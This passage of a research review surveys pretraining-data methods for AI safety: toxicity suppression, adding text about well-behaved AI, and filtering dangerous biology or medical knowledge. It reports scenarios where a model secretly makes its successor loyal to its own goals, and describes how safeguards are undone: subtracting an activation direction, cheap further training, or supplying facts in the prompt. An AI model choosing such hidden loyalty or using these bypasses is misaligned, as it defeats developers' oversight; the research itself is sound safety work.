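Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token, and $\nabla \log p$ is the change in the parameters that would raise it fastest. The vectors $g_{\text{toxic}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ are the corresponding changes for samples of toxic and harmless output, and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. The score is high if learning the token pushes the model towards toxic output more than towards harmless output. Without subtracting $g_{\text{safe}}$, common words such as "the" would also score high.

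Deleting influential documents didn't work well. In an early test with a simpler score, the researchers removed the most influential half of the corpus, and toxicity fell by only a third. They therefore kept the text and reversed its effect. They selected about 2% of tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones, and changed the training objective to

$$\sum_{\text{other tokens}} \log\frac{1}{p} \;-\; \sum_{\text{selected tokens}} \log\frac{1}{p}$$

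Training lowers this quantity, so it makes the selected tokens less probable in their contexts and all the others more probable.

The table gives results for a 1-billion-parameter model on RealToxicityPrompts. Half the prompts were toxic, and Detoxify scored the output, so the rates can't be compared with rates scored by Perspective. The fourth method, reward-augmented decoding, uses a second model to steer the first model's word choices away from toxicity.

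| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 18.7 |
| Deleting pages with banned words | 0.45 | 18.5 |
| Deleting pages with high toxicity scores | 0.36 | 18.6 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 0.14 | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 0.07 | 22.2 |

IF-Guide reduced toxic output far more than either kind of deletion, but it also made the models clearly less fluent. Perplexity rose by the equivalent of 0.17 nats, about as much as with the strictest toxicity filter in DeepMind's experiments with C4. The models trained on only a billion tokens, repeated four times, and the loss of fluency might be smaller with more data. When the researchers applied the method to an already pretrained model, fluency barely fell and most of the safety gain remained.

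The penalised model still has a representation of toxicity. Coalson and colleagues identified the direction in its activations that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. Adding this direction had no effect, but subtracting it made the model respond to every prompt with toxic output. Someone with a copy of the model could do the same.

Scoring is also slow. Scoring a billion tokens with a 160-million-parameter model took 7.5 hours on an H100, so scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would take more than 110,000 hours. FineWeb-Edu's classifier needed 6,000 hours.

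### Adding text about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues compared removing and adding text more directly than the SafeLM study did. They tested whether stories and articles about dangerous AI teach a model to behave dangerously. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, then gave the models thousands of scenarios with a choice of two actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own.

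| Pretraining text | Harmful choice, scenarios covered by the added text | Harmful choice, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, even though the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text and the blocklist deleted about 9% of the pretraining corpus. Doing both gave about the same result as adding the examples alone.

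The added documents closely resembled the test. Language models wrote thousands of them about each scenario in the first column, usually explaining why an AI chose the good action. The second column is the fairer test, and its result was just as strong. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting well in a long task with real tools.

The difference remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered one. Its average score on seven ability tests was 4 points lower. Adding the documents only in the last billion tokens of training gave most of the benefit and lowered the average score by 2 points. Testing the method this way also takes less compute, since a full pretraining run took about 20,000 H100 hours.

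### Safety text at the end of pretraining

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (July 2026) studied this last stage more closely. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, already trained on 49 billion tokens, with 500 million more. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers, followed by criticism and corrections. After identical fine-tuning that included refusals, both versions refused harmful requests about equally often.

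The difference appeared only when the researchers used DPO to train both models to give more helpful answers, so a developer who tested them just before this stage would have had no reason to prefer either. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text version and by 24.0 in the safety-text version. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, finding greatest common divisors, also lowered the rates, by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively.

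The safety text worked better when it came last. When the researchers trained a model on the safety text and then on 500 million tokens of DCLM, its refusal rate later fell by about 36 points on average, compared with 21 when they reversed the order.

The benefit also shrank as the amount of earlier training grew, from 9 points after 49 billion tokens to 3 after 504 billion and about half a point after 4 trillion. Tests with smaller amounts of safety text suggest that the benefit depends on its proportion of the training data. If so, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the first result. The safety text also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. Much of what the safety text preserved was therefore a general tendency to refuse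 requests.

### The cost of rewriting 100 billion tokens

The cost of rewriting depends mostly on the size of the model that does it. The cheapest estimate uses July 2026 commercial prices for Llama 3.1 8B, which *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives as $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.08 per million written. At those prices, rewriting 100 billion tokens costs $5,000 for reading and $8,000 for writing, if the new pages are about as long as the originals.

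Published GPU times give higher figures. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 3 million tokens an hour on an A100, the chip before the H100. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports 23,703 H100 hours for about 38 billion tokens, with each copy of the model running on four chips. The table scales these rates and the SYNTH corpus's rate to 100 billion tokens at $2 an hour.

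| Basis | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial price, Llama 3.1 8B | – | $13,000 |
| SYNTH | 7,700 | $15,000 |
| *Rephrasing the Web* | 33,000 | $67,000 |
| *Rewriting Pre-Training Data* | 63,000 | $125,000 |

Deleting harmful text avoids the cost of rewriting it, but it needs the same harm scores, which can be expensive. Scoring SafeLM's 600 billion tokens would take about 240 H100 hours, or $480, at the speed of FineWeb-Edu's small classifier. Having a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B read them all would cost $30,000 at the commercial price, more than twice the cheapest estimate for rewriting. For a developer who already scores pages with a language model, rewriting the harmful ones would therefore add perhaps 50% to the cost.

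Using smaller models could reduce the cost of rewriting. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found that text rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model was generally about as useful for training as text from a model 27 times the size. However, they tested knowledge, reading and reasoning, and explaining why a passage is harmful without losing its facts may be harder. One of their more complicated prompts worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model.

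Even the lowest estimate for rewriting, $13,000, is a large addition for a model as small as SafeLM. Pretraining it on 600 billion tokens would take roughly 7,000 H100 hours, or $14,000, judging by FineWeb's test models, which are about the same size. The same rewriting would add about 0.5% to 5% to the $2.75 million cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

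## Deep Ignorance and the removal of dangerous knowledge

In the SafeLM experiments, pretraining on only the safest text left a model slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests. Developers can also filter training data to limit what a model knows. A model that was never trained on the specialist literature on biological threats should be little help to an attacker, even if it complies with every request. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of them work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

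Deep Ignorance is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters on questions and answers. Post-training doesn't help much either, because users can typically undo it with a few hundred steps of further training.

### A blocklist and a classifier

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more instructional and specialist text.

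Deep Ignorance uses a two-stage filter. The first stage is a blocklist of technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. Any page with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus, as 91.6% of the pretraining documents did. A classifier, ModernBERT-Large, can then sort the flagged pages into sensitive material and ordinary biology.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the last one. In a milder version, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents, clearing almost half of those flagged. The researchers accepted the strict version's extra deletions because they considered a missed document worse than a wrongly deleted one.

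Deep Ignorance estimates that the classifier added 0.83% to the computation for training. That understates the use of hardware, because the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s, or about 2,900 GPU hours. This is about 11% of the 26,000 or so GPU hours it would take to pretrain one of these models at the speed of FineWeb's test runs. The GPUs may have been idle for much of the filtering run, since the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. The filtering also has to be done only once, however many models are trained on the filtered corpus.

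### Knowledge before and after filtering

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are mostly harmless in themselves but associated with dangerous expertise. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can beat chance without knowing the facts. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and they checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

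The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject, lowered the score slightly more. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on MMLU's non-biology subjects or on three tests of common sense and reading.

The unfiltered model was itself weak at biology. The researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the original questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much a filter would reduce a leading model's biology ability.

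### Further training on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text with nothing about biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method, but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. Circuit breaking had evidently hidden knowledge that was still in the model.

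The 305 million tokens amount to only about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that this much training would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, and point out that the WMDP collections and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

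That argument doesn't apply to every kind of model. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size up to 3 billion parameters. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, and most such sequences are already public.

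### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A model can also use facts it never learned in training if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. This matters because many assistants now search the web and read what they find.

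Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of methods withstood both further training and a supplied text. A person who can find the right paper can read it without a model, so the model adds less than one trained on the subject would. A filtered model's ability to use supplied text could even be useful in a product that the developer hosts, since the developer could give only trusted users access to a specialist library.

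The researchers also tried to replace the missing facts with false ones. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with errors and added the altered papers to the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that biology-related text, even when wrong, helped the models guess the answers.

### Knowledge and disposition

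These results seem to contradict the 4chan and SafeLM experiments, in which including some harmful text in pretraining made the corrected models safer. O'Brien and colleagues tested several SafeLM models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to tamper with than the unfiltered ones.

*Deep Ignorance* attributes this to the two kinds of filter removing different things. A model learns precise specialist knowledge, such as the result of a particular experiment, from a small number of documents. If those documents are missing, the model has no other source and has to learn the knowledge from scratch. Rudeness and compliance are dispositions, which the paper calls "propensities", and they need no precise knowledge. A model that has never read an insult about a referee can still produce one, because it knows the word "referee", knows words for stupidity and has seen people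 disagree. It can likewise learn compliance from any ordinary text in which someone follows an instruction.

Earlier results fit this account. Even DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter didn't bring toxic output close to zero. But if a fact appears in 2,000 documents and a filter catches 99% of them, only 20 remain, far fewer than the 1,000 or so examples that Merullo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model needed.

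O'Brien and colleagues present the explanation as speculation, and nobody appears to have tested it by removing both kinds of text from the same corpus. The studies also measure different things, since SafeLM's attack success rate counts the requests a model complies with, while WMDP-Bio counts correct answers. A filtered model that complied with harmful requests but gave useless advice could have a high attack success rate and a low WMDP-Bio score.

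The line between the two is also less sharp than the examples suggest. Some dangerous abilities may depend on reasoning from general science, which a model could piece together from ordinary text, much as it does an insult. Filtering out specialist documents would do little to prevent those abilities.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their main change was to filter individual tokens instead of keeping or deleting whole documents. If a page about indoor farming has one sentence on food poisoning, for example, a token filter can remove the medical words and leave the rest.

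They tried this in two ways. The first, called loss masking, keeps the medical tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The second also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

To find the tokens, they started with a tool that breaks the activations of Google's Gemma 2 into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They marked tokens that strongly activated medical features and trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. The classifier, built on a 224-million-parameter network pretrained partly on medical papers, had an F1 score of 0.89. One built on ModernBERT-Large, the larger general-purpose network that O'Brien's team used, scored 0.81.

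The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. They expressed the damage as a compute slowdown, which is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical papers. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal, and it grew with model size for both methods.

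A factor of 7,000 is easier to interpret as a difference in model size. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for such experiments, a model with $N$ parameters needs roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

Training compute scales with the square of model size, so dividing the compute by 7,000 divides the size by $\sqrt{7000}$, or about 84. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted about as well as an unfiltered one with 21 million parameters. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The figure of 7,000 appears to depend on extending the trend beyond the measured sizes, since 21 million is well below the smallest model in the experiment, but the large gap between the two methods does not depend on this.

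Tests of medical knowledge showed the same pattern as the losses. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Models trained with token filtering answered open-ended health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep.

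### Refusing questions on an unknown subject

Refusal training still worked on Rathi and Radford's models with medical tokens removed, probably because such a model only has to detect unfamiliar words to refuse. The loss-masking version supports this explanation. Its training data still included medical words as context, so they were less unfamiliar, and it refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

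However, keeping a model unfamiliar with a subject is a crude way to make it refuse questions. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about one medical field and refuse those about another would probably have to keep text about the first field in the corpus.

### How much harmless text a strict filter discards

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of up to 1 billion parameters and reported how their document filter performed at several thresholds. They ranked FineWeb-Edu's documents by medical content and removed the top 20% of the corpus. This caught 99% of the medical documents, but with a precision of 0.45, meaning that 55% of the removed documents were about something else.

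If medical and other documents have the same average length, the harmless text discarded comes to

$$0.20 \times 0.55 = 0.11$$

or 11% of the whole corpus. The other 9% is medical. Applied to all 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the filter would throw away about 140 billion harmless tokens and still leave more than a billion medical ones.

The same calculation works for two looser thresholds. Glarou and Jaggi don't give the precision for the middle row, but it follows from their F1 score of 0.78.

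| Medical documents caught | Precision | Corpus removed | Harmless text lost, as share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.94 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 85% | about 0.72 | about 11% | about 3% |
| 99% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |

Going from 85% to 99% removes harmless text amounting to another 8% of the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi chose the strictest setting because earlier work had found that a model picks up a subject quickly when even a few documents get past the filter. Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their classifier's labels and similarly found that when the error rate was low, a small increase made the filter much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter threshold, but then the models got worse at everything else.

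In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, removing the harmless text did not visibly reduce the models' general ability. The models trained on only about 20 billion tokens, so plenty of other text was available to replace what was removed. A developer whose training run uses the whole corpus would have to repeat text or train on less.

### Adding suppression to the filter

Glarou and Jaggi's own proposal, DETER, also uses the deleted documents. Once every 50 training steps, it adds a step in the opposite direction on a batch of medical text, which makes the model less likely to produce that text. IF-Guide does the same with toxic tokens. DETER's extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

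The table compares four methods at 1 billion parameters. The losses are for the correct answers to exam-style questions, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text needed to train a model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. After pretraining, the unlearning method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations on medical text.

| Method | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Medical tokens needed |
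|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filter | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filter, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filter with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression removed more medical knowledge than either filter alone and did less damage to biology knowledge than the token filter. Undoing it took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about 20 times as much as undoing document filtering, but only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

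The figure of 0.10 million tokens for document filtering is far lower than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in large part because the studies used different tests. They also used different subjects and model sizes. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, which partly reflects getting used to how medical papers are written. Models evidently recover the style of a subject much faster than its facts. When Glarou and Jaggi checked three smaller models at the stopping point, those with document filtering were no better at medical questions than before. At 521 million parameters, for example, the loss on correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's at first and 1.54 above it afterwards.

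### What developers have published

Before *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

Anthropic published results the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model from scratch. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they describe this as a 33% cut:

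$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = 0.33$$

The drop also amounts to about three fewer correct answers in every hundred. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose didn't fall significantly. The model knew little about the subject to begin with, so there was little to remove. The researchers left for later work the question of whether the removal would withstand further training.

Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods on test documents that a language model had written. The best method, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of harmful content and asked it to judge each document, had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned scored 0.94. But when Sonnet reviewed the pages that the smaller model had flagged, the resulting filter did not reduce dangerous knowledge at all. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too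 much from the artificial test documents. A high F1 score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work.

OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, out of the pretraining text for its open-weight gpt-oss models, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how far someone could misuse these models, says OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. This is much milder than the filtering by O'Brien or Glarou, and neither of OpenAI's two documents on it compares gpt-oss with an unfiltered version.

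Developers of biological models have gone further. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins. ESM3-open became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but only slightly worse for other proteins.

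Filtering also creates a problem for a company that sells to both the public and vaccine researchers, because it produces a single model without the knowledge the researchers need. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, published in July 2026, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. Anthropic and the company AE Studio tested a method that adds a removable group of neurons for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete that group from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory.

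In models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the subject out, and the resulting models resisted further training about as well. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for either approach to separate.

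For the strongest models, protection still depends heavily on screening what users ask. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026 with OpenAI's biological risk filters on users' questions switched off. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, the model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before.
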